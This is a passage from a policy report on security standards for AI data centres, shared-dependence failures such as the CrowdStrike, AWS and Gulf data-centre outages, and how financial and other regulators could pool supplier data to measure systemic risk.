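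The matches are only partial. The European provision on updates applies when the operator installs firmware, so it does not clearly require a check at every start. NIST's high baseline has the same gap, because it leaves out the separate control for start-up checks. The Chinese standard describes such checks, but only as something operators "may" carry out. DORA's provisions apply to the operator only through its contract with the bank. The HIPAA clause is so general that an operator could probably meet it without checking firmware signatures.

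None of the five provisions specifies a test in which someone with administrator rights tries to install altered firmware. The shared test would therefore give every regulator stronger evidence than its own rule requires. An operator might object to the extra work, but it would need to run the test only once for all the regulators.

The control does not cover every risk. A valid signature shows where firmware came from, but the firmware may still have flaws. If an attacker stole the manufacturer's signing key, controllers in many data centres could accept the same malicious update and still pass the test.

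### Similar words, different strength

A crosswalk's reliability depends on the judgement behind each match. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 Coverage Analysis* compares the AI Controls Matrix with NIST's SP 800-53 and usefully lists what SP 800-53 lacks. For example, SP 800-53 covers ordinary penetration tests but not attempts to copy a model through its answers. Other entries look wrong. The explanation for the "AI Cache Protection" control is about where models come from, and the one for a control on telling prompts apart is about fairness testing. A regulator that relied on the table without reading the controls could accept evidence about the wrong subject.

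The Secure Controls Framework, a private project, uses a method called Set Theory Relationship Mapping to classify how far two requirements overlap, including whether one contains the other. The project publishes its control set in a machine-readable format and updates its mappings regularly. However, the mappings are a private group's interpretations of the law. NIST's own mapping from SP 800-53 to its guidance for AI developers was still pending in January 2026.

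Regulators could reduce the danger if each approved the column for its own law and stated how strict each control must be. The assessor could then follow the strictest version, such as testing 300 controllers instead of 20, unless two requirements were incompatible. If China accepted only one kind of cryptographic product and a US agency accepted only another, the operator would need separate equipment, but the crosswalk would at least show the conflict before the operator bought the servers.

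### Matching the level to the use

If regulators required SL5 everywhere, most customers could not use the systems that complied, even if they could afford them. A hospital needs to send records to a model and receive answers quickly, which is difficult on a network with no outside connections. Small operators would have to leave the market, and their customers would move to the few large companies that remained.

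RAND's levels avoid this if regulators assign them by use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), on protecting research ideas, similarly describes the protection needed against each class of attacker but leaves organisations to decide which ideas justify it. Its two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary business practice, while the two highest may require isolated buildings and restrictions on staff travel and remote work.

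An operator could also apply different security levels within one site. The developer's unreleased weights might need SL4, while a hospital's small model might need only SL2 with a strict limit on recovery time. The separation between the two would have to include the management plane.

Companies may choose too low a security level because others bear part of the harm from a theft, so a regulator could set a minimum for the most dangerous models and let customers choose a higher one. The regulator could use RAND's levels to define that minimum, but would need another way to decide which models are dangerous enough to require it.

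### What to publish

Attackers can learn from a detailed standard which defences to expect, but some defences work even when attackers know about them. A thief who knows that an enclave releases only 1 megabit per second still has to wait six months for the weights, and knowing that a controller checks signatures does not help anyone forge one. RAND's report lists many attacks, most of which criminals or states have already used.

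Test results are more sensitive than requirements. A file showing that 40 controllers in Frankfurt still accept altered firmware would help an intruder until the operator fixed them. RAND's SL4 measures include identifying which details of the security system need special protection. Regulators could publish the controls and the crosswalk, let inspectors see detailed results at the operator's site, and share only summaries with one another.

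However, a regulator that receives only a summary, such as a 98% pass rate for controllers, cannot tell whether the other 2% run a bank's payment system. It could ask which services are affected without asking for the machines' addresses or the exact flaw.

### Keeping the framework up to date

AI hardware and attacks change faster than standards bodies usually work. NIST's January 2026 outline of its overlay for predictive AI uses the 2025 edition of NIST's list of attacks on AI. The overlay is still unfinished, and NIST's November draft taxonomy already updates that list. The SL5 draft has a longer horizon, but its accelerator requirements depend on chips that manufacturers have yet to design.

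Because the framework is divided into parts, the catalogue can stay the same for years while experts revise the overlay more often. In the firmware example, the requirement to reject unapproved software would remain, and only the list of components or the accepted types of signature would change. An operator could keep most of its evidence and repeat only the affected tests.

Laws are harder to update. If one regulator accepted the 2026 overlay and another the 2028 version, the operator would again have to satisfy two sets of requirements. Each regulator could refer to the current version and give operators, for example, 12 months to switch. But this would give the body that maintains the overlay considerable influence over the law, and governments may be reluctant to give that influence to a foreign agency such as NIST or to a task force that includes the companies being regulated.

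## What outages and attacks have shown about shared dependence

Three recent failures show how many organisations can depend on one supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. In October 2025, a software bug disrupted the main US cloud region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Many AI services run on the same clouds and could fail in the same ways, although none of these cases centred on AI compute.

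The suppliers' own reports are the best sources on technical causes, although each company has a reputation to protect. They contain little about the harm to customers, which regulators and journalists cover better.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of an attack. It runs deep inside Windows, so a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly updates it with small files that describe new attack methods. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a file released on 19 July required the software to check 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. The software tried to read the missing item from beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the last item, so the software never tried to read it.

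CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. A staged release, which CrowdStrike did not use, might have confined the crashes to a small first group. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage it could cause. The number of machines running the software took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reported its loss figure about a week after the outage, when costs were still rising.

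Certification did not catch the fault. CrowdStrike puts each new version of its software through Microsoft's testing programme, along with the latest content files at the time. The July file came months after the version that introduced the mismatch, so the programme could not have tested it. Periodic audits of an AI data centre's firmware likewise cannot test updates released after the audit.

Suppliers were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, between 2022 and 2023. FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* describes how the regulator still needed to contact firms during that outage to understand its effects. Some affected firms provided services that other regulated firms relied on, which made the disruption worse. A bank that had never bought CrowdStrike's software could therefore have lost a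 service because of the outage. Firms varied widely in how promptly and fully they notified the regulator.

The FCA found minimal harm to consumers, and that firms that had mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, quickly understood their exposure and could limit the damage. This is the most direct evidence from the three cases that knowing about dependencies in advance helps. However, the FCA was partly judging its own resilience rules, and it gives no figures comparing recovery times for firms with and without such maps.

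### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use, became unreachable in the northern Virginia region at 7:48 on a Monday morning, London time.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the system that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. One program writes plans for directing traffic, and three independent copies of another program apply them. AWS created three copies to make the system more resilient. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the previous one, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its older one. The other copy then deleted the older plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the database.

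Engineers restored the database in just under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on the database to keep track of them. When the database came back, this system had to re-register so many servers that its requests timed out before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers started without working network connections, and automatic health checks took some healthy equipment out of service.

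Existing servers kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones for hours. A large AI training run in the region might have continued only until its next hardware failure, unless the developer had a spare machine already running.

The failure also affected customers in other regions. Users of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not use one common type of login in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up user groups in Virginia. Customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support system had switched to another region as planned, but a component that supplied account information blocked legitimate users.

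Users filed more than 17 million reports on Downdetector of problems at 3,500 organisations during the AWS outage, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. That article puts the duration at 15 hours and 32 minutes, an hour longer than the times in AWS's account indicate. The number of reports is a weak measure of harm, because a failed hospital scheduling system might have produced only a few, while Snapchat and the gaming platform Roblox were among the most reported services.

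In the UK, the outage restricted access to Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the tax authority's website, according to Financial Institutions News. AWS named no customers in its account, so it did not explain why these services depended on Virginia. A bank's contract might not have revealed the connection either, even if it named the locations that DORA requires, because a service that runs in Ireland could still need a login system in the United States.

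The UK Treasury had been able since January 2025 to place AWS under direct oversight as a critical third party, but had not done so. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to ask why, apparently while the outage was still under way (Computer Weekly). A Treasury official later said that choosing the companies would take about six months once the regulators had supplied a list. The first four designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, almost nine months after the outage (Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations*).

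The Treasury must have known during its delay that AWS was important in general, since Parliament had created the power with such suppliers in mind. It was harder to know who depended on which AWS systems. The new oversight should help with financial firms, but according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, it covers only the resilience of services to that sector. It does not cover the tax authority's website, which failed in the same outage as Lloyds' services.

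### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE before sunrise on 1 March 2026, and how debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks, which followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran, damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

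AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are meant to fail independently. The strikes seriously impaired two of the UAE's three zones. The third kept operating, but some of its services depended on the damaged zones and were also affected, according to AWS updates preserved in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) by the outage-tracking website Pingoru.

Customers of several large banks, including Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, had trouble with mobile apps and phone banking. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that people also could not pay for taxis or order food. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) says it was unclear whether the damage to AWS directly caused the banks' problems. The Stack reports that an unnamed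 source told Reuters the outage had affected financial institutions that relied on AWS. The timing makes a connection likely, but a technical account from one of the banks would be stronger evidence.

The central bank's public statements leave it unclear how much the banks were disrupted. On 5 March its governor said that banks were operating "without disruption nationwide" (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*). The banks may have restored their apps by then, or he may have meant the main payment systems. But by 10 March the central bank had given banks short-term permission to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). The UAE normally has strict rules about keeping customer data in the country, so officials probably considered the risk serious.

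The damage also affected companies through other suppliers. Kong, which sells software for connecting applications, tried to move affected services to other zones in Bahrain, but critical AWS services there were not responding either, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). The same conflict affected both countries, so Bahrain was not a reliable fallback.

MongoDB runs databases for other companies on AWS. Its status page, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), shows service in Bahrain worsening several weeks after the first strikes. By 26 March customers could not modify their databases there, and by 1 April the databases had stopped working and customers could not move them or restore them from backups. A company that bought its database from MongoDB might not have listed AWS among its suppliers, yet it was just as exposed.

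On 2 March AWS expected repairs to take "at least a day", but by early the next day it warned of a prolonged recovery and advised customers to consider moving elsewhere. On 30 April it expected recovery to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the backup arrangements there could withstand.

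In a statement quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS said most customers had re-established their operations in other regions. This does not show how many customers lost data or whether any of those customers ran essential services. Moving might be harder for customers with AI systems, because the new region also needs spare accelerators. Justin Copie, who runs a company that partners with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. He has an interest in further expansion, but a hospital with a complete backup of its AI model would still need somewhere to run it.

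Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. A bank's physical risk can therefore depend on who else its cloud operator serves, which the bank may not know and cannot control.

### Theft and quiet sabotage

All three failures were obvious within hours because services stopped. A theft of model weights does not interrupt services, and the developer may not report it, just as OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to the authorities. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare.

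Sabotage can also pass for an ordinary fault, and the CrowdStrike case suggests how far it could spread. A faulty update, released by mistake, reached millions of machines through a trusted update system in little over an hour, and the crashes alerted everyone to it. An attacker who controlled a similar system for accelerator firmware could slightly corrupt results without crashing anything, so no crashes would prompt anyone to withdraw the update quickly. This is an inference from how updates work and does not show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

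### Whether different rules would have helped

Two of the three failures began with software errors and one with a military attack. All three could have happened even if every country had identical security laws.

A common rule requiring companies to release updates in stages would probably have limited the CrowdStrike crashes. But CrowdStrike could have adopted the practice on its own, as it did afterwards, and a single regulator could have required it of the firms it supervised. The right control is also easier to identify after a failure than before. Common rules could increase the danger if they led every operator to buy the same approved security product, because one faulty update would then reach all of them.

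The AWS bug would have been harder for an assessor to catch, because it depended on an unlikely sequence of delays and AWS's own engineers had missed it. An assessor who asked whether the address system had independent backups would have found three copies and probably rated it well. Testing how AWS restarted its server management system after a long interruption might have been more useful, and AWS said it would add such tests.

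Rules that require data to stay in a country may have contributed to the harm in the Gulf. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that such rules can make it harder to move critical data when its location is under threat. The central bank's temporary permission fits this argument, but neither ORF nor Semafor identifies a bank that lost data because of the rules. Banks could also have kept a copy with a different operator inside the UAE. Harmonisation would not necessarily have helped, because if all the Gulf states had adopted the same strict rule, their banks would still have had to keep data within reach of the attacks. An agreement to recognise secure storage in one another's countries, or further away, would have given banks more choice but reduced control over who could access the data.

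These three well-known failures show that harm from shared dependence can cross sectors and borders, and that some of the affected organisations did not know in advance how it would reach them. They cannot show how often such harm occurs, because they are extreme cases and customers may never hear about a fault when a backup system works.

### The missing information

Public records were unreliable even on basic facts such as duration. Pingoru lists the Bahrain outage as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, although AWS never restored the region's data. MongoDB marked its own notice as resolved in September to tidy up its status page, but said the problem continued. A regulator that relied on these labels would badly miscalculate how long the disruption lasted. Public updates on Bahrain also became scarce, because AWS said on 3 March that it would send further updates directly to affected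 customers.

Authorities may have known more than they published, and AWS says it notified the relevant authorities about the permanent losses. Still, the cases suggest that common reporting could have supplied five kinds of information.

| Information | Why it mattered | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Which essential services rely on a supplier, directly or through others | The FCA found that affected firms were supporting other regulated firms | Customers and the suppliers between them and the operator |
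| Which distant systems a service needs | Logins in other AWS regions relied on Virginia | Operator |
| Where the fallback is and what could disable it | Kong's fallback in Bahrain was failing too | Customers and suppliers |
| When service stopped and when it fully returned | Status pages used "resolved" for unfinished incidents | Operator and suppliers |
| Likely recovery time and data at risk | A forecast of "at least a day" preceded permanent losses | Operator |

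The last two items belong in incident reports, and a common format such as the Financial Stability Board's FIRE could help regulators compare them. Regulators need the first three before an incident. If the UAE's central bank had known on 1 March which banks kept all their copies in the damaged zones, it could have contacted those banks first and offered them permission to move data within hours. This might have saved some data or restored some services sooner.

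No single company could have supplied the whole list. AWS knew that MongoDB rented its machines, and MongoDB knew which companies kept databases on them, but only those companies knew what would stop working without the data.

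## How regulators could measure systemic risk with common data

To combine what AWS, MongoDB and MongoDB's customers knew during the Gulf outages, a regulator would have needed them all to describe services, suppliers and sites in the same way. EU financial regulators already collect descriptions like these from banks and insurers. Their register is the closest thing to a working model, but it covers only finance and leaves out details that matter for AI compute.

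### What a regulator needs to measure

The simplest measure of systemic risk is the number of critical services that would stop if a particular supplier or site failed. Spending is a poor substitute, because a hospital may pay very little for a login system that every ward needs. If a service has a working backup, the regulator should count it against the supplier or site and its backup together. For example, a bank that can run its fraud detection in either of two cloud regions loses that service only if both regions fail.

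Concentration is how much a sector relies on its largest suppliers. Regulators can measure it by adding up the shares of the three largest suppliers, or by using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares. For four equal suppliers, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. For one supplier with 70% and three with 10% each, it is 0.52. Both methods understate concentration if the suppliers share equipment. If three of the four equal suppliers rent machines in the same cloud region and the fourth uses another, the first region runs 75% of the services, and the index for regions is 0.625.

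A regulator also has to compare how long a customer would need to move a service with how long it can manage without it. A hospital that can manage for four hours but needs three weeks to move has no real alternative, however many suppliers there are. Customers' fallback plans may also rely on the same spare machines. If 21 customers each need 500 accelerators and the only fallback region has 3,000 free, only six can move. Each plan may look sound to the customer's own regulator, because the shortage becomes visible only when someone adds up the demand from all the plans.

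Indirect dependence is harder to find. A clinic may buy scheduling software from a company that uses an AI model, and the model's developer may rent machines from an operator in a particular region. The regulator has to follow this chain and ask at each step whether the service would stop without the next supplier. If the software uses AI only to suggest wording, the clinic can keep working without the model and should not count as dependent on it.

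All these figures describe how much damage a failure would do. To judge how likely a failure is, the regulator needs evidence of how well the operator protects the shared site, such as the results of firmware and recovery tests.

### Three regulators and one cloud region

Suppose three regulators supervise a country's banks, hospitals and electricity companies. Each oversees ten critical services and investigates any supplier that at least five of those services rely on. In every sector, four services run in the same cloud region, so no regulator investigates. Three more in each sector run elsewhere but cannot work without an AI model that its developer hosts in that region.

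| Sector | Run in the region | Run elsewhere but need the AI model | Would stop if the region failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Hospitals | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Electricity companies | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All three | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Adding up the regulators' direct figures would not be enough to prompt an investigation, because 12 services out of 30 is 40% and each regulator investigates only at 50%. Including the nine services that need the model raises the total to 21 out of 30, or 70%. Each regulator would then also count seven of its own ten services, so it could investigate alone.

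Pooling data mainly makes the hidden links easier to find. All nine depend on one developer, so all three regulators could use a single answer about where it hosts the model. With pooled data, the government would also know to prepare for losing payments, patient care and electricity on the same day, rather than for three separate problems.

Average failure rates would not reveal this danger. Suppose the shared region has a 1% chance of failing completely in any year, and compare it with running the same 21 services on 21 separate hosts, each with the same 1% chance and no shared weaknesses. The last column assumes that the shared region's chance of failing is only 0.1%.

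| In one year | 21 separate hosts | Shared region | More reliable shared region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of services that fail | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 19% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | About 1 in 560,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 21 fail | 1 in 10⁴² | 1% | 0.1% |

The average is 21 × 0.01, or 0.21, for both separate hosts and the ordinary shared region. But the chance that all 21 separate hosts fail in the same year is 0.01²¹, which is practically zero, and even then they would probably fail on different days. A regulator who looked only at how often outages happened might prefer the shared region, because it would have no outages in 99 years out of 100, while at least one of the separate hosts would fail in about one year out of five.

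Sharing a host can still be sensible, because a large operator may protect its machines far better than 21 small operators could. In the last column, each hospital is ten times less likely to lose its service than it would be on its own host. But the country's chance of losing all 21 services together in a year is still more than 500 times its chance of losing at least five separate hosts.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Separate hosts may run the same security software, as CrowdStrike's customers did, and a regional fault may stop only some services, as in the AWS outage of 2025.

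### DORA's register and the 19 critical suppliers

DORA requires every financial firm in scope to keep a register of its contracts for computing services, using standard templates from a 2024 Commission regulation. Firms identify each supplier by a code, such as the legal entity identifier, so that one company under two names is not counted as two suppliers. They also record which function a service supports, whether that function is critical, how hard the supplier would be to replace and in which country it stores the data. For critical functions, they also list important subcontractors.

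The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities used these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee directly. They collected the data, then assessed how critical each supplier was, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A supplier can object before the decision becomes final.

The authorities use four criteria to decide which suppliers to designate, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains. They consider how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services, and how important the firms that rely on it are. They also consider how much those firms depend on it for critical functions, whether directly or through subcontractors, and how difficult it would be to replace. The criteria don't cover how well the supplier protects its systems, which the authorities examine after designation.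 A poorly defended supplier is therefore no more likely to be designated than a well-defended one of the same importance.

On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers, which has 19 names. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) adds IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* also lists data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms.

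The joint oversight scheme does not yet include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI models. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that these companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The authorities have set no timetable.

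Banks often use a model through another company's software, so the model's developer may appear in the register only as a subcontractor, if at all. The location field records only a country, so it would not have distinguished the two badly damaged AWS zones in the UAE from the third. Two banks could also both enter "United States" even if one relies on data centers in Virginia and the other on data centers in Oregon.

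### The UK's critical third parties

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored the risk from cloud providers since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate critical third parties, and the Treasury first used it in July 2026.

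The Treasury designated five more suppliers as critical third parties on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that this brings the total to nine and that the government expects the number to stay small.

Form3, a payments company, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. A bank that buys from Form3 therefore relies on those clouds too, but less on any one of them than if Form3 used only one. A list of suppliers would not show this, so a regulator would need to record both which clouds Form3 uses and how Form3 uses them together.

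Designated suppliers must send the regulators a self-assessment and attend a review meeting every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. From 2027, financial firms must also report more detail about the suppliers they rely on. The UK named its first nine critical suppliers before this reporting began, whereas the EU collected its registers first. The UK's approach was quicker for obvious candidates such as the large cloud companies, but without the data it is easier to miss a little-known supplier that many banks reach through other companies' products.

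In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has designated the largest cloud companies, some of which also sell AI models, but no company that mainly develops such models.

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle are now on both the EU and UK lists. The three EU authorities and three UK regulators signed a memorandum of understanding on 12 January 2026 to coordinate their oversight. It sets out how the two regimes will cooperate while remaining legally separate, according to Mondaq's *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers*. The memorandum could let the authorities compare what an operator tells each of them about the same region. But it covers only finance,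 so it would not include the hospital or electricity regulator from the example.

### What regulators have found so far

*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that outside suppliers caused about a third of the IT failures in the first annual report under DORA. EU regulators concluded that IT risk was highly interconnected and international. To judge systemic risk, a regulator would also need to know how much harm each failure did and how many began at the same supplier, which the one-third figure does not show.

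Some of the best public figures on AI come from surveys of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) summarises them. In 2024, outside suppliers implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. When the firms listed their main suppliers, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the names, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

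Reliance on a few model developers therefore appears to have grown quickly, but it was not necessarily dangerous. The firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material to their business. But they were judging their own dependence and may not have known which other suppliers a product relied on. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time in AI.

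Other countries have found similar patterns. In a 2024 survey by Switzerland's financial regulator, more than 90% of respondents that used AI used chatbots from AI companies. Many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. Chatbot use alone is a weak measure of systemic risk, because an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot can also write them without one.

Researchers can also measure dependence on a service by observing what changes during an outage. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors relied on ChatGPT enough for its outages to affect trading. Regulators could make similar comparisons in other sectors, for example by checking whether hospital appointments fall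 when an AI service is down. This method works only after a service has failed, but it does not require organizations to report their dependence accurately.

The FSB also asked its members how they monitor AI, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collect AI data every year, and none does so more often. Most use surveys to count AI applications and identify who built them. A few ask how critical the applications are, but the FSB found little evidence that authorities examine in depth whether firms could replace them. The surveys rarely include AI suppliers.

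Attention to AI has grown since then. In August 2026, the FSB's chair warned governments about the risks of the most advanced models (Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). The FSB has also published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI (Hodge (2026), *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). Good practice helps each bank, but no bank can see how many others have chosen the same fallback region.

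### What common data would have to contain

The FSB's report lists indicators of reliance on AI suppliers. The FSB wrote them for finance, but most would work equally well for hospitals or electricity companies. The table matches some of them to the measures above and adds what a regulator would need to know about AI compute.

| Measure | Indicators from the FSB | Additions for AI compute |
|---|---|---|
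| Dependent services | Registers of critical AI services; number of systemically important firms that rely on them | The model and cloud region, and whether the service can run without the model |
| Concentration | Number of critical services per supplier or group of connected suppliers; market shares | Shares by region and site as well as by company |
| Ability to move | Cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers | Type and number of accelerators needed, and where customers expect to find spare ones |
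| Indirect links | Share of bought-in applications that rely on AI; suppliers' own dependencies | Operators that the developer uses; shared management planes and firmware |
| Protection | Reports of incidents at AI suppliers | Dated results for individual controls |

Regulators can combine such data only if each entry means the same thing in every sector. Identifiers are the easiest part to standardize. Legal entity identifiers already exist, but a regulator also has to link subsidiaries to their parent company. The FSB finds that technology companies increasingly supply chips, cloud services and models together, so a bank with three apparently separate suppliers may depend on one group. Sites are harder to identify because a cloud region is not a legal entity and has no such identifier. Authorities would have to agree on a code for each region and zone, and operators would have to report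 when a service moved.

A common definition of a critical service would take longer. Sector laws define critical functions for their own purposes, and a hospital may call nearly everything critical while a bank lists only payments. The regulators in the example could then add up 30 services that are not comparable. They could reduce the problem by recording how many hours each service can be down before it causes serious harm. The limit might be four hours for a hospital's service and two days for a bank's, but anyone could count how many services in the pool would cause serious harm if they were down for a day.

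PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers who advise the US president, similarly recommended performance goals for critical infrastructure that define the minimum level at which essential services must continue. An electricity company might set a goal for how many homes it must supply during an emergency. A regulator could then ask whether the company could meet that goal without its cloud region, which is more precise than asking whether the region is important.

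Definitions of AI also need work. The FSB found that when firms buy a model and modify it, some record it as a third-party model and others as their own. If a regulator counted only third-party models, it could miss a bank that made a small change to a purchased model and recorded it as its own. It would be safer to ask who trained the original model, who hosts it now and what would happen if either company stopped supporting it.

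Regulators also need common incident categories, because without them they can underestimate a supplier's failures. The OECD warns of "blind spots" where an incident falls outside one jurisdiction's rules and nobody reports or deals with it. The FSB recommends its FIRE format for reporting incidents consistently, including those that involve AI. If the register and the incident report used the same identifier, a regulator could look up which services rely on a failed region.

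Control results must also be comparable, which is the purpose of the shared assessment described earlier. Regulators could then use the pooled data to identify which weaknesses to fix first. A firmware flaw in one region is more urgent if 21 critical services depend on that region than if two do.

Technical choices also affect how easily a customer can switch suppliers. The FSB points out that customers can store an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. They can then keep using it if its developer fails, although they still need suitable accelerators. A customer of a closed model may have to stay on the developer's chosen cloud. A pooled register should therefore record the model's licence and the hardware it needs. The FSB also warns that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

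### Carnegie's proposals and dependence in both directions

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky look beyond finance and argue that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern in AI but think the stakes are higher. If an AI control system failed at a utility, people might lose power or water.

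They recommend that federal and state governments, companies and other organisations apply established methods of managing technology risk to AI in critical infrastructure now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. They believe the AI industry has enough momentum to absorb the cost of measures that make it more resilient. They also expect AI to replace some human workers, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. A regulator should therefore ask regularly whether a service can run without its AI model, because a hospital that could manage without it in 2026 may no longer have the staff to do so in 2029.

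The case for acting early is especially strong for data collection. An electricity company can easily ask where a supplier hosts its model while negotiating a contract, but reconstructing that information for hundreds of existing contracts would take much longer. Regulators might choose the wrong categories while the technology is still changing, but they can add a field to a register later.

Pendleton and colleagues also stress that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps run the electricity grid, while data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A register that recorded only what customers need from operators would omit what operators need from infrastructure.

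Suppose a storm cuts power to a cloud region whose generators have fuel for 48 hours. The local electricity company normally restores power in 24 hours with the help of an AI system hosted in that region, or in 72 hours without it. If the storm also cuts the company's connection to the AI system, the generators run out a day before the power returns. The cloud operator and the electricity company may each have a reasonable emergency plan, but someone would have to read both plans together to see the flaw. To find such circular dependencies, a regulator would need to record each site's power supplier and how long the site can run without it.

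The US has no pooled register of this kind. PCAST recommended that CISA's National Risk Management Center develop a "National Critical Infrastructure Observatory" to study the strengths and weaknesses of US infrastructure. The observatory could combine records from several sectors, but CISA has since shrunk and may not lead on AI. ARI (2026) has mapped how AI infrastructure and other critical sectors depend on one another. A sector-level map helps make the case for oversight, but in an emergency officials would need to know which electricity company relies on which region.

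### Protecting the combined data

A list of the sites whose failure would stop the most hospitals and banks would be very useful to an attacker. Six EU governments made a similar objection to a single portal for incident reports. Attackers already know the largest cloud regions are important, and the EU and UK publish the names of their critical suppliers. The greater danger is revealing less obvious weak points, such as a small login company on which 40 hospitals depend.

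Each regulator could keep the names of its own banks or hospitals and send the pool only the supplier, the region, the number of dependent services and how long those services can wait. A thief would then get much less from the pool than from a complete map. In the example, the three regulators could arrive at 21 of 30 without naming any hospital. If the region failed, each regulator would contact the organisations on its own list. They would still have to share the name of the AI developer to find the nine indirect links, and a small number can identify a company in a sector that has only one or two.

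### What suppliers will not or cannot tell

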